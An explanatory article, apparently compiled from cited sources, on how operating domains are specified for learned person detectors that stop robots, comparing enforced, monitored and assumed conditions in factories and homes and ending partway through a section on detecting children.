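# Operating domains for person detection: factories and homes compared

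## What a person detector does and what an operating domain is

A person detector is software that uses sensor data to report whether a person is present and usually where. Machine builders want these detectors, most of which are now machine-learned, so that robots can work near people without a fence. An operating domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system should work safely, such as how bright the room is, how fast people move, and what else is moving. No learned detector finds every person in every circumstance, so a safety claim about one has to specify its operating domain.

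Evidence that a robot arm in a factory cell stops when a person comes near may be worth little for the same arm in a kitchen, even with the same cameras and software. The cell is surrounded by a steel fence with one locking gate, the lighting stays constant all shift, and everyone with a key has been trained. In the kitchen, a four-year-old may crawl out from under the table, low sun may come through the window, and a neighbour may walk in carrying a large cardboard box in front of her chest.

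### From camera image to stopped arm

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for a factory robot arm. The detector takes camera images and outputs bounding boxes, which are rectangles around each person or vehicle. The system uses these boxes to determine whether a person is present in the monitored area, and if so, the arm stops. Detectors commonly give each box a confidence score as well, and an engineer sets the score below which the system ignores a box.

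A miss (a false negative) occurs when a detector fails to report a person who is present, and the miss rate is the share of people present whom it misses. A false alarm is a report of a person where there is none. Lowering the score threshold usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. This is often a good tradeoff for safety, because a false alarm stops the arm unnecessarily, while a miss lets it keep moving towards a person. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore wrote the safety requirement for the learned part of their system in terms of misses alone, requiring a sufficiently low miss rate "within the defined ODD". ODD (operational design domain) is the term used in the standards for an operating domain.

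False alarms still affect safety indirectly, because an arm that halts every few minutes for a coat on a chair gives its users a reason to switch the detector off. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers to the main standard for machine controls, lists a new requirement that designers must minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function.

### Safety functions and Performance Levels

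A safety function, such as stopping for a person, is one whose failure can directly raise the risk of injury. DGUV describes the function as running from the triggering event to the safe state, through sensors, logic and the parts that control power to the motors, so the detector is only one part of it. Its specification must include the permitted response time and the demand rate. For the arm, a demand is an occasion when a person comes close enough that the arm must react to avoid harm. The standard covers only functions with more than one demand a year, and demands are far more frequent than that in both the cell and the kitchen.

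ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery* (2023), grades safety functions on five Performance Levels (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. The middle column below lists the bands given in *Performance Level (PL)*, a page from the industrial controls maker Schneider Electric. The right-hand column converts them into years of continuous operation, at 8,760 hours a year.

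| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The performance level (PL) a function needs depends on the risk. IFA (2017), the accident insurers' research institute, explains the usual method, a decision tree with three questions: whether the likely injury is reversible, whether people are exposed rarely and briefly or more often than once every 15 minutes, and whether someone in danger could get out of the way. The mildest answers lead to PL a and the worst to PL e. IFA's example of a paper-cutting guillotine needs PL e because its operator reaches under the knife all day. The answer to the third question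 depends partly on the operator's qualifications and likely reaction, so an arm that needs one level among trained staff could need a higher one in a kitchen, even with the same motors and speed.

The scale applies to small kitchen machines as well as to factory installations, though ISO based most of its examples on stationary factory machines. It does not fit learned software well. A Performance Level describes the ability to perform a safety function "under foreseeable conditions", so it applies only under those conditions. Much of the calculation behind it concerns components that wear out or break, but a detector can miss a person bending to tie a shoe even when the camera, cable and computer are all working properly. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. Kurzidem and colleagues still chose PL b as the target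 for their detector, although converting misses into failures per hour is far from straightforward.

### Why a learned detector needs a written domain

Older protective sensors need much less description. The guillotine in IFA's example has a light curtain, a row of beams across the open side of the machine, and the cut stops as soon as something interrupts a beam. A switch on a guard door works similarly. An engineer can write the trigger for either device in one line (beam broken, door open), and the light curtain responds the same way to a hand, a sleeve or a broom handle. These devices also have operating conditions, but there are few of them and none has to define a human being.

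A learned detector is useful because it can tell people from other things. The arm in the Fraunhofer study should stop for workers but keep moving when an automated transport vehicle passes. To do this, the system has to separate persons from non-persons in an array of pixels, and nobody can write down the rule for that. Kurzidem and colleagues call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful where an exact specification is impossible ("what defines a human?"), which also leaves testers with nothing exact to test against. They propose letting the training data represent the specification and using the operating domain to determine which data to collect. If the domain lists crouching people, the data must contain them and a test without them is incomplete. If the domain doesn't mention posture, nobody can tell from the document whether a missed crouching person counts as a defect.

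A drone-detection project shows in more detail how an operating domain is used, although it concerns neither factories nor homes. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera system that detects intruding drones. The team first defined the domain by physical conditions: drones between half a metre and one metre across, between 6 am and 10 pm, in light from sunny to slightly cloudy. They then translated these into image properties, such as the number of pixels a drone covers, the mean brightness, and an even spread of drone positions across the frame. Their data did not meet the last requirement, because the drone sat in a narrow area at the centre in 70% of cases. A model trained on such images could have learned to associate drones with the middle of the picture, so the team cropped and recombined images until the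 positions were even.

Without the written entry, the team would have had no standard for judging the original data inadequate. They addressed the shortfall with cropped and recombined images, partly because real footage is expensive to collect. These images formally satisfy the entry, but they are weaker evidence than footage of real drones entering from the side.

### Where the idea comes from

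The idea of an operating domain, as used here, comes from automated driving. SAE International, an engineering society, defines it in its document J3016 as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including restrictions of place, weather and time of day. The same document defines the levels of driving automation, and a system's level means little unless its domain is also given. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* gives the example of a parking function that needs no driver, but only within one mapped campus. Operating the same function outside that campus counts as unsafe.

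In 2020, the British document PAS 1883 supplied a vocabulary for describing operating domains. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) added international rules for the format. Both use the same three headings.

- **Scenery** is whatever stays in one place. On the road that means lanes, junctions and signs; for the kitchen arm, walls, worktop and window.
- **Environmental conditions** cover weather, light, airborne particles and data connections. Steam from a pan would go here.
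- **Dynamic elements** are movable objects and actors, including the automated machine itself. People and pets belong under this heading.

ISO classifies a drawbridge as scenery because its location is fixed, even though it opens and closes. By that test, a refrigerator door is scenery and a kitchen chair is a dynamic element.

The drafting rules in ISO 34503 matter more in practice than the headings. Boundaries must be objective, so a car that can cope only with light rain needs an entry such as "below 2.5 mm per hour". Entries may depend on one another. A car's permitted speed might drop from 70 km/h on a dry road to 40 km/h in rain, and an arm could have a similar rule for dim light. A broad entry also covers everything beneath it, and a named zone covers everything inside it, except what is explicitly excluded. For the arm, a domain that reads "kitchen, persons present" therefore covers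 a child under the table, so whoever writes it must either commit to detecting that child or explicitly exclude the case.

Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* extends the definition of an operating domain beyond roads to any AI system, on the grounds that a narrower environment has fewer unexpected situations and is easier to make safe. The examples range from robots in safety cages to very slow surveillance robots in public spaces.

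### The domain on paper and the conditions in the room

An operating domain is a specification, and the actual conditions in a room may not match it. ASAM, an association that develops data formats for the car industry, warns that practitioners often confuse the two. ASAM uses "operational domain" to mean the actual conditions, while aviation engineers use it to mean a specification, so "actual conditions" is the safer term.

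*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a domain "as specified" from the domain "as operated". Its example is a learned component for take-off, specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound). Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they overlooked a requirement and will discover it in service, in which case the domain as operated extends to perhaps Mach 0.5.

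An instrument can at least reveal that kind of gap, since Mach 0.45 is plainly above the limit. Kaakai and colleagues also describe a worse kind, which they call novelty, where data lie inside the domain on every listed parameter but would lie outside it if one more parameter were listed. In the take-off example, the missing parameter is air temperature. Warm air changes the Mach number, so the component receives a reading that looks normal but is wrong for the circumstances. Monitoring during operation may not catch this, because designers who had known which feature to check would have included it in the domain. The same could happen in a kitchen if the domain lists brightness and distance but not contrast with the background. Both listed parameters could be within limits while a person in a dark dressing gown stands in front of dark cupboards.

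A domain exit occurs whenever the actual conditions fall outside the operating domain. The robot need not move for this to happen. An arm bolted to a worktop, for example, can leave its domain because the sun has gone down.

### Safe, provided these conditions hold

Every safety claim for a learned person detector therefore applies only under specified conditions. For autonomous vehicles, safety researchers at the University of York divide the claim into three parts: the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, they may have to restrict them further.

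Restricting the operating domain makes the claim easier to prove but can also make it useless. If the domain requires an empty kitchen floor and the floor is never empty, the argument may be sound, but the detector will protect nobody. So it matters what makes each condition hold. The following working labels are for comparing factories and homes, and do not come from any standard.

An **enforced condition** is kept true by a physical or organisational measure, such as a locked gate that keeps children out of the cell. A **monitored condition** is not enforced, but equipment checks it while the robot runs. For example, a light sensor can detect that the kitchen has become too dark. An **assumed condition** is neither enforced nor monitored. The factory domain of Kurzidem and colleagues puts human walking speed at 1,600 millimetres per second and records as an assumption that this limit applies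 to everyone the safety function covers. Someone who runs past the arm breaks that condition, and recording the assumption provides no way to detect this.

The same condition can be enforced in one place and monitored or assumed in another. The locked gate enforces "no small children within reach." In the kitchen, that condition could be monitored if a sensor reliably checked for it, but it is assumed if it appears only in the manual. Enforcement can also fail, such as when somebody props the gate open, which is a good reason to combine it with a check. IFA's guard door keeps people out, and a position switch stops the drives when the door opens. The unlisted parameters that worry Kaakai and colleagues fit none of these labels, because nobody can enforce, check or knowingly assume a condition that isn't on the list.

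## Specifying and enforcing the domain in a factory

Kurzidem and colleagues placed their robot arm in an indoor hall that is about as favourable a setting as a person detector can get. The people in it are trained workers, who may walk where they like and carry things such as tool boxes. They share the floor with automated guided vehicles (AGVs), driverless trucks that move goods. The arm stands in a fixed spot and has a known reach. It stops for workers but need not stop for AGVs, because the team does not count a collision with one as a safety hazard.

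The team assumes that the vehicles have their own non-AI safety functions that stop them for workers, and does not examine these functions in the study. The safety of the hall therefore depends on functions that the arm's designers have not checked.

### How the domain is built

The team borrowed its three headings from PAS 1883, the British road vocabulary, and filled them in for a production hall.

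*Environment* covers airborne particles, illumination and ambient temperature. The list of factors comes from two standards: IEC 60721-1 (1990), which classifies environmental conditions by severity, and DIN EN 60654-1 (1994), which covers climatic conditions for industrial measuring and control equipment. The team left out noise and mechanical loads, and assumed that other measures deal with vibration and electromagnetic interference.

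The *dynamic elements* are people, vehicles, and whatever people move or carry. The team based body size and movement speed on DIN EN ISO 7250-1, a standard on human body measurements, and ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

*Scenery* covers the layout of the hall, including the background behind a person, fixed structures, and places where something could hide a worker or throw a shadow. The team names no standard for this heading. Somebody has to walk round the particular hall and write down what is in it.

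None of these standards deals with machine learning, and a table of body measurements or climate classes would not have prompted anyone to list the weaknesses that the team later found in its detectors. The detectors could miss people hidden behind a box they were carrying, people in unusual poses, and people in unexpected clothing. The team discovered this by collecting images and looking for situations in which detectors perform poorly. It expects to extend the domain whenever a model turns out to be sensitive to an unlisted factor, so a test passed under one version of the domain doesn't cover conditions added later.

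Standards also change, so an entry that includes a number should cite the document and edition the number came from. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the new edition of the main industrial robot standard has absorbed ISO/TS 15066. Kurzidem and colleagues list both the 2016 specification and the 2025 edition.

### The speed entry and a worker who runs

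The team published one entry of its domain in full and says that all the others have the same form.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Dynamic element |
| Aspect | Human person |
| Category | Speed of movement |
| Limits | Walking speed 1,600 mm/s; speed of arms and legs 2,000 mm/s; acceleration 2,000 mm/s² |
| Assumption | The limits apply to all personnel whom the safety function covers |

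The limits are well drafted, since each has a unit and anyone could check the first with a stopwatch. The walking limit is 5.8 km/h, a brisk walk. A person who accelerates from standing at the permitted rate reaches it after 0.8 seconds and 64 centimetres.

The walking limit matters because it determines how far away a person must be when the arm starts to stop. Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, worked this out for a small arm watched by a ceiling camera and a learned detector. Leaving out small terms for measurement error, they used

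S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + ½ v_r T_s

where S is the minimum separation, v_h the speed of the person, v_r the speed of the robot, T_r the robot's reaction time and T_s its stopping time. Their arm moved at 500 mm/s, reacted in 28.3 milliseconds on average and took 400 milliseconds to stop. In that time a person walking at 1,600 mm/s covers 685 mm and the arm covers 114 mm, so the separation has to be about 800 mm.

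For a worker running at 4,000 mm/s (14 km/h), the same formula gives about 1,830 mm. If the engineer has set the boundary at 800 mm, the worker crosses that distance in 0.2 seconds, but the arm needs 0.43 seconds to stop. The arm therefore hits her even if the detector finds her in the first frame and the safety function works as designed.

The 800 mm boundary leaves less margin than it appears to, even for someone walking. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues measure it from the arm's base, and the arm with its gripper reaches 663 mm. A person who crosses the boundary while the arm is fully stretched towards her is 137 mm from the gripper and reaches it in 86 milliseconds. The team compares this with the reaction time of 28 milliseconds and concludes that the robot would react, but the robot would not yet have stopped. The team adds that its programmed routine never stretches the arm that far, so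 the safety claim also depends on that routine.

Kurzidem and colleagues had a precedent for leaving out running. ISO 13855, the standard on how far from a machine its safeguards must be, uses the same two speeds. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that the formula in the 2024 edition multiplies the system's response time by 1,600 mm/s for a walking person or 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm, then adds two allowances. ISO limits the scope of that edition to the protection of people aged 14 and over, and states that running, jumping and falling "are not considered". It describes the speeds as proven in practice and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower.

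So a light curtain positioned by this formula has the same gap as the learned detector, and factories have accepted that gap for years. This is some evidence that the gap is tolerable in a factory, where people mostly walk, but it isn't evidence about other places.

An engineer could cover the runner by raising the limit from a radius of 800 mm to 1,830 mm, but the circle would take up five times as much floor and the arm would stop far more often. A ban on running costs nothing and would count as enforcement on paper, but people would break it when they were in a hurry or frightened. Measuring a person's speed may be better. The team's three ceiling cameras record depth as well as colour, so the system could in principle calculate speed from successive positions, though the team does not report doing this.

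### No standard domain for industrial automation

Standard domain descriptions exist for automated driving and autonomous trains, but Kurzidem and colleagues report that industrial automation has none. They attribute this partly to the great variety of uses. A warehouse and a press shop, for example, have little in common. They suggest that large language models could extract requirements from existing safety standards and use-case documents, with safety experts adding their own knowledge, but they don't report testing this.

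In the meantime, every project writes its own list. An assessor can check whether the entries are precise but has no reference list to show which are missing, and the domains of two halls are hard to compare line by line. This is less of a problem in a factory because measures can enforce some conditions, and a condition that is firmly enforced needs little description. If a fence keeps everyone away from a machine, nobody has to specify how fast they walk or what they wear.

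### Fences and gates

A fence enforces the simplest condition, that nobody is within reach while the machine runs. To check it, an engineer measures the distance from the fence to the machine, then opens the gate while the drives are running and confirms that they stop. The interlock, a position switch on the gate, repeats part of this check every time someone opens the gate. The fence does not protect a person who is still inside when a colleague closes the gate and restarts the machine. ISO 13855 therefore also covers where the manual safety controls must be in relation to a person inside the guarded space.

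The newest machines on the factory floor still depend on barriers, the oldest safety measure. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes humanoid robots from the American company Agility working inside a Plexiglas cage in an auto-parts factory. Better person detection alone would not make it safe to remove the cage. An arm on a pedestal stops where it is when it loses power, but a two-legged robot can fall over. Some of these robots weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), so cutting the power when a person approaches could injure that person. Designers do not yet have a safe state for a walking robot, and a barrier avoids the need for one by keeping people away. An expert panel at ISO is working on stability and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

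But a barrier works only while it stays in place, and many people defeat guards, which means disabling them deliberately, for example by taping down the gate switch or unbolting a panel. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (February 2024) gives the newest figures, from a survey that IFA ran between 2020 and 2022. The 839 respondents, most of them workplace safety professionals, estimated that people defeat the safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in their companies. This figure includes 17.2% where the safeguards are defeated only for particular tasks and then restored, and 10% where they are defeated permanently. DGUV regards the machines in the permanent group as especially dangerous because they also endanger people who don't know the safeguards are disabled.

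The type of guard makes a large difference.

| Safeguard | Respondents who say people defeat it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked gates | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers | 14.9% |

DGUV attributes this to people finding light barriers and similar devices less of a hindrance. The tasks respondents named most often fit this explanation. They were troubleshooting (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). In all three, a worker has to see the machine move to find the fault or adjust the tool, so switching it off doesn't help. If the manufacturer hasn't provided a safe mode for the job, such as very slow movement, the worker has a practical reason to bridge the switch.

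These figures are estimates from people who chose to answer a questionnaire that IFA distributed through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, not counts of machines. People who had recently found a bypassed device may have been more likely to reply. Still, an older study with a different design suggests a similar scale. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and investigated about 200 machines for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). According to DGUV's summary at the time, protective devices were bypassed permanently or temporarily on at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines. Most of the affected machines were recent and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules, so old technology does not explain the bypassing.

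The fall from 37% to 27% is weak evidence of progress, although 57.3% of the later respondents thought that the practice had declined over ten years. DGUV's 2024 report describes the older result differently, as over a third of the *safeguards* on *metalworking* machines. The later survey's estimate for wood and metal companies is 39.6% of machines, so if the older figure describes metalworking, that sector may not have improved at all.

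Weaker evidence of the same kind comes from Britain. Small-scale research for the workplace safety regulator (HSE) found that managers, supervisors and operators of computer-controlled machine tools regarded defeating the interlocks as normal. HSE warns that the finding may not hold for the whole industry.

Estimates of the harm also come from experts. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) attributes a good quarter of all machine accidents to defeated guards, and EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports about 10,000 such injuries a year in Germany. These numbers are hard to check because the accident insurers said in 2006 that their published statistics did not explicitly identify such cases.

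The 2024 report's findings about managers may be its most useful result for anyone writing an operating domain. Half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the defeated guard. In companies that tolerate the practice, people defeat the guards on an estimated 33% of machines, against 22.9% elsewhere, and twice as many respondents report an accident. This correlation does not show that tolerance causes the accidents, but it suggests that whether a gate stays locked depends partly on management, which an engineer cannot assess by testing the gate on the day of delivery. If somebody later tapes down the switch, the domain will still list the locked gate as an enforced condition when it is only an assumption.

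Learned detectors could make workers less likely to defeat safeguards. When IFA asked what would prevent this, the most frequent answer (72.4%) was intelligent safeguards, including cameras that can tell people from machinery. A safeguard that stops the arm only for people gives workers less reason to bypass it. However, people can also cover a camera or change a threshold, and the survey has no figures on that.

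### Badges, induction and the people they let in

Workers and the arm share space in the Fraunhofer hall, so much of the enforcement has to happen at the door. The draft ISO robot standards define an industrial environment as one to which the public has no access or only restricted access. A badge reader and an induction course ensure that everyone inside is old enough for the figures in ISO 13855 to apply and has been told the rules. The employer can verify both conditions from the door log and the training records.

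A log entry shows that a card opened the door but not how many people walked through, and a training record does not show what the trainee remembers. Training content also varies. In the 2024 survey, 59.9% of respondents said their companies regularly discuss defeated guards in training, while 9.8% said the subject never comes up.

Visitors and contractors pose different problems. A visitor may have had ten minutes of instruction and be wearing a long winter coat. The usual remedy is an escort, who has to watch both the visitor and the machines. A contractor has a badge and knows about machinery, but may also defeat its safeguards. Of the respondents, 21.3% had seen the manufacturer's own staff do this in their companies, typically during installation and test runs. Several reported that fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with substitute parts for defeating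 the switches. DGUV worries about the example this sets.

Cleaning and maintenance violate several of the domain's conditions at once. A technician may kneel beside the arm in protective clothing, with the gate switch bridged and a work lamp shining from below. According to Kurzidem and colleagues, a common detector may fail to find someone crouching or lying on the floor, because most training images show people walking or standing upright. An analysis that treats these violations as independent rare events will underestimate how often they coincide. Cleaning can be excluded from the domain and done with the arm's power cut. Fault-finding requires the arm to move, so it needs its own mode with its own conditions.

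### Zones for driverless trucks

ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, defines zones that come close to being an operating domain. They link clearance, speed and person detection, as a good domain should. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) reproduces part of the table that defines the zones. A truck may drive at its rated speed in an ordinary operating zone if it has more than half a metre of clearance ahead and on both sides, and its person detection is active at PL d. If the detection is muted, which means temporarily switched off, the limit falls to 0.3 metres per second. The area then counts as an operating hazard zone and needs floor markings or extra warnings.

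The vendor Fabrico describes two stricter types of zone. Only trained staff may enter a restricted zone. A confined zone has a fence or similar barrier that keeps everyone out, so the trucks inside can run with fewer protective measures. The standard also sets climatic limits, such as a minimum indoor temperature of 5 °C. A truck for a cold store falls outside these limits and needs its own assessment.

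These zones help the robot arm by keeping vehicles to known places and known speeds. Most verification happens before the first delivery run. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition, contains a binding annex on preparing the operating zones, tests for the detection of persons, and a section on commissioning. Somebody can measure the half-metre clearance during commissioning, but a worker can remove it a week later by setting a pallet down in the strip, and the paint on the floor does not prevent this.

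A larger gap concerns people who move. TÜV Rheinland explains that the truck must stop before its rigid parts touch a *stationary* person, but that the standard does not cover people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path. ISO 13855 treats running similarly. Both standards cover ordinary situations and leave sudden ones to training and caution. Kurzidem and colleagues rely entirely on the truck's own safety functions to handle encounters between truck and worker, so this gap presumably remains in their approach.

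Responsibility is also split. According to Fabrico, the manufacturer certifies the truck, while the integrator or the operating company is responsible for routes, zones and the site's risk assessment. The logistics department can change the scenery in the detector's domain without the detector team knowing, for example by moving a route so that tall loads pass between a camera and the arm.

### Lamps and workwear

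Fixed lighting keeps brightness within a range, which a technician can verify with a light meter at several points and times of day. Brightness may be the easiest condition in the hall to enforce and monitor, since light sensors are cheap. A lamp can fail in one corner while the hall's average brightness stays normal, so the sensor has to measure the light where people approach the arm. Roof windows and open loading doors also let in daylight, which the lighting system can't control.

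Kurzidem and colleagues warn of a subtler risk in the training data. If all the good examples are in bright daylight and all the bad ones are in the dark, a model can learn to rely on the brightness of the picture instead of the shape of a person. Steady lamps do not remove this risk, and they may hide it. If every image from a hall shows the same lighting, nobody finds out how the detector behaves with half the lamps off until lamps fail during operation.

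People in the factory should look roughly like the people in the training images. This condition is harder to write down, but clothing rules can enforce it, and a supervisor can check at the door that everyone is wearing the prescribed jacket. The jacket also needs testing, because whether it helps or harms detection depends on the training images. Kurzidem and colleagues list uniforms and fire protection suits among the things that can stop a detector from recognising a person.

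Safety regulations can make a worker harder to detect. The hall's description says that all mandatory occupational safety regulations apply, and for certain tasks these may require a suit that covers the whole body. Such tasks are also likely to be among the dangerous ones. The team suggests adding images of unusual clothing and protective gear to the training data, and its own test set includes fully covered people. If a hall uses such suits, its domain has to include them. Leaving them out would make the domain simpler but would exclude the workers who most need the arm to stop.

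Carried objects raise a similar problem, since a box can hide most of a person from one camera. Banning them would make the hall useless because carrying things is part of the job. The team mounted three cameras at different angles so that another can still see the person when one is blocked, and added a conventional motion detector as a fallback. Whether the remaining cases are rare enough depends on the layout and the size of the boxes, so the domain should limit box size.

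### Vests and tags

Another approach is to have people wear a device that signals their presence, so the robots don't have to recognize them by appearance. Amazon uses a vest of this kind in warehouses where robots carry shelves of goods. At one site in California, 25 to 30 people per shift wear it. A technician who needs to pick up a fallen item activates an "access path" on the vest and walks onto the floor, and the robots slow down or choose another route. Robots that come too close to the technician stop.

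TechCrunch reported in January 2019 that before the vest was introduced, workers marked by hand the grid cells where they intended to work, and the traffic software routed the robots around those cells. If a worker forgot to mark a cell, it was left unprotected. The vest moves with its wearer and lets the robots detect the person from farther away. Brad Porter, then a vice-president at Amazon Robotics, told TechCrunch that the company also relied on training, physical barriers, process controls and sensors on the robots.

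The vest replaces the need to recognise every human shape with a simpler condition, that everyone on the floor is wearing a vest that works and is switched on. A tester at the entrance can verify this in seconds. Checking it on the floor is much harder, because the system receives no signal both when nobody is there and when somebody is there without a vest. In Amazon's account, the wearer also has to activate the path, so a manual step remains.

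That is why a rule requiring vests needs a fence, or at least a strictly controlled entrance. Amazon keeps two of its robot types, Hercules and Titan, in areas that only authorised specialists may enter. Its newer Proteus moves freely around a site and uses sensors to detect and avoid what is in front of it. Like the Fraunhofer arm, it has to deal with whoever is there.

### Who comes near a working cell

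Most domains are based on what designers expect people to do. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells from Operator Occupancy*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) instead observed what people did. They installed a camera in two working robot cells at two German industrial partners and recorded people's positions over several shifts. Software estimated each person's pose, projected it onto the floor plan, and classified the activity as work at the cell or unrelated passing traffic.

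In both cells, people spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the safety zone. Passing traffic differed noticeably between the two cells, and the team concludes that a zone suited to one cell does not readily transfer to another of similar size and equipment. An engineer who copies the domain of a similar cell nearby may therefore misjudge how people move in and around the new one, even if the machines are the same.

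To compare possible zones, the team replayed the recorded movements against each one and counted the stops that would have followed. It proposed reducing the safety distance for one cell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. A safety engineer reviews each proposal, and the camera never controls the robot. The calculation still uses 1.6 metres per second as the worst-case speed, so a smaller zone may also remove margin that would have helped protect someone running. The team plans to track the speed of approaching people in later work.

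The team says that two cells are very few, and confidentiality agreements kept it from publishing the full data. The results show where people stood but don't separate employees from contractors or visitors. Still, the method could provide at least some measurement of a condition that is otherwise assumed.

Persuading companies to use it was hard. No customers beyond the two partners agreed to take part, and even the partners were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Their reluctance is understandable, but it means that the domain is examined most closely before anyone has worked in the cell, and that companies are then slow to accept new evidence about the people in it.

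### The conditions sorted

The table applies the three labels to a hall like the one in the Fraunhofer study that has the measures described above. The last two rows cover other workplaces. Where a row has two labels, the second depends on equipment that checks the condition while the machine runs.

| Condition | What holds or checks it | Label | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only trained people aged 14 or over are in the hall | Badge door, induction | Enforced | Visitors, someone following a badge holder through the door |
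| Brightness stays in range | Fixed lamps; light sensor near the arm | Enforced; monitored if the sensor is fitted | Local lamp failure, daylight |
| Clothing resembles the training images | Work rule, check at the door | Enforced, weakly | Protective suits, new workwear, visitors' coats |
| Trucks keep to known routes and speeds | Zones under ISO 3691-4 | Enforced | Changed routes, pallets in the clearance strip |
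| Trucks stop for people | The trucks' own safety functions | Assumed by the arm's designers | People who step into the path |
| At least one camera can see each person | Three ceiling cameras | Assumed | Large boxes, tall loads, a covered lens |
| Nobody walks faster than 1,600 mm/s | Nothing; a speed measurement could check it | Assumed | Running, stumbling |
| Vibration and electromagnetic interference stay harmless | Measures outside the study | Assumed | New machinery nearby |
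| Nobody is inside a fenced cell while it runs | Fence; gate switch | Enforced and monitored | A defeated switch or a removed panel |
| Everyone on a robot floor wears an active vest | Controlled entrance, work rule | Enforced | A forgotten vest, a flat battery, a path not activated |

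## What changes when the detector is in a home

An employer decides who enters the factory hall, what they wear and what training they need first, and several of the conditions enforced there depend on that control. A householder can also decide who enters, but mostly lets people in, such as the children's friends, a grandmother with a walking frame or a plumber. These visitors get no training on the robot before they enter, and its maker never meets them.

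The headings used for the factory domain also apply to a home, with pets added alongside people under dynamic elements. The difference is in who can keep each condition true. In a home, the maker can do this for some conditions and the householder for others, but many are outside anyone's control. The measurements below come from streets, a warehouse and a daycare centre, not private homes, so they are indirect evidence at best.

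### A boy at a robot show

In June 2026, a video spread online of a humanoid robot kicking a boy at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. The robot was a Unitree G1 wearing a blue clown wig, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026). Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China* describes dozens of spectators, including children, watching from close range as it performed a choreographed martial-arts routine. The robot spun with one leg extended and hit the boy in the stomach. He was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff were slow to react. The park paused the performance, according to Chinese state media cited in East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026).

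The kick is an example of uncontrolled admission. The routine was safe only while nobody stood within a leg's length of the robot, and on the video that condition seems to have depended on the crowd keeping back. Children walk up to interesting machines, so a domain that relies on them to keep their distance rests on an assumed condition, even though some people online blamed the boy for standing too close. The cause of the kick is unclear, and none of these reports mentions a person detector, so it is not evidence that a detector missed the boy.

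A home has the same problem but no staff. A householder can keep people out of the kitchen while the arm is running if the kitchen has a door that locks and a switch that stops the arm when the door opens, but many kitchens are open to the living room. Makers of humanoids say they know of nobody seriously hurt by a humanoid, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. That is little reassurance about homes, because *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) still describes household humanoids as prototypes.

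### Children

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, compared detection of children and adults, though only in street scenes. They ran eight detectors on images from vehicle-mounted cameras, which showed 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of the adults and 43.89% of the children. These were fairly easy cases, because the team labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. At night, the miss rates rose to 37.72% for adults and 63.20% for children, although the figure for children is based on a small sample (the published percentages all fit a total of 71 children).

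The relative gap between adults and children was largest among the better detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 5.24% of adults but 26.06% of children, about five times the rate. PRNet, the weakest of the eight, missed 44.69% of adults and 61.25% of children. Children made up only 3% of the people in the images, so an overall miss rate would show almost nothing about how often a detector misses them, and a maker has to measure their miss rate separately.

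Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up fewer pixels. If that is the main cause, the gap between children and adults should shrink in a kitchen, where a child two metres from the camera fills much of the picture. But a child that close is also more likely to be partly out of frame, and a chair can hide half of her. The street figures are therefore a good reason to test detectors on children in homes, but a poor estimate of the results.

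*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined how hiding different body parts affects person detection in street scenes. At one score threshold, hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. This is a problem in homes, where tables, worktops and the backs of sofas mostly hide legs.

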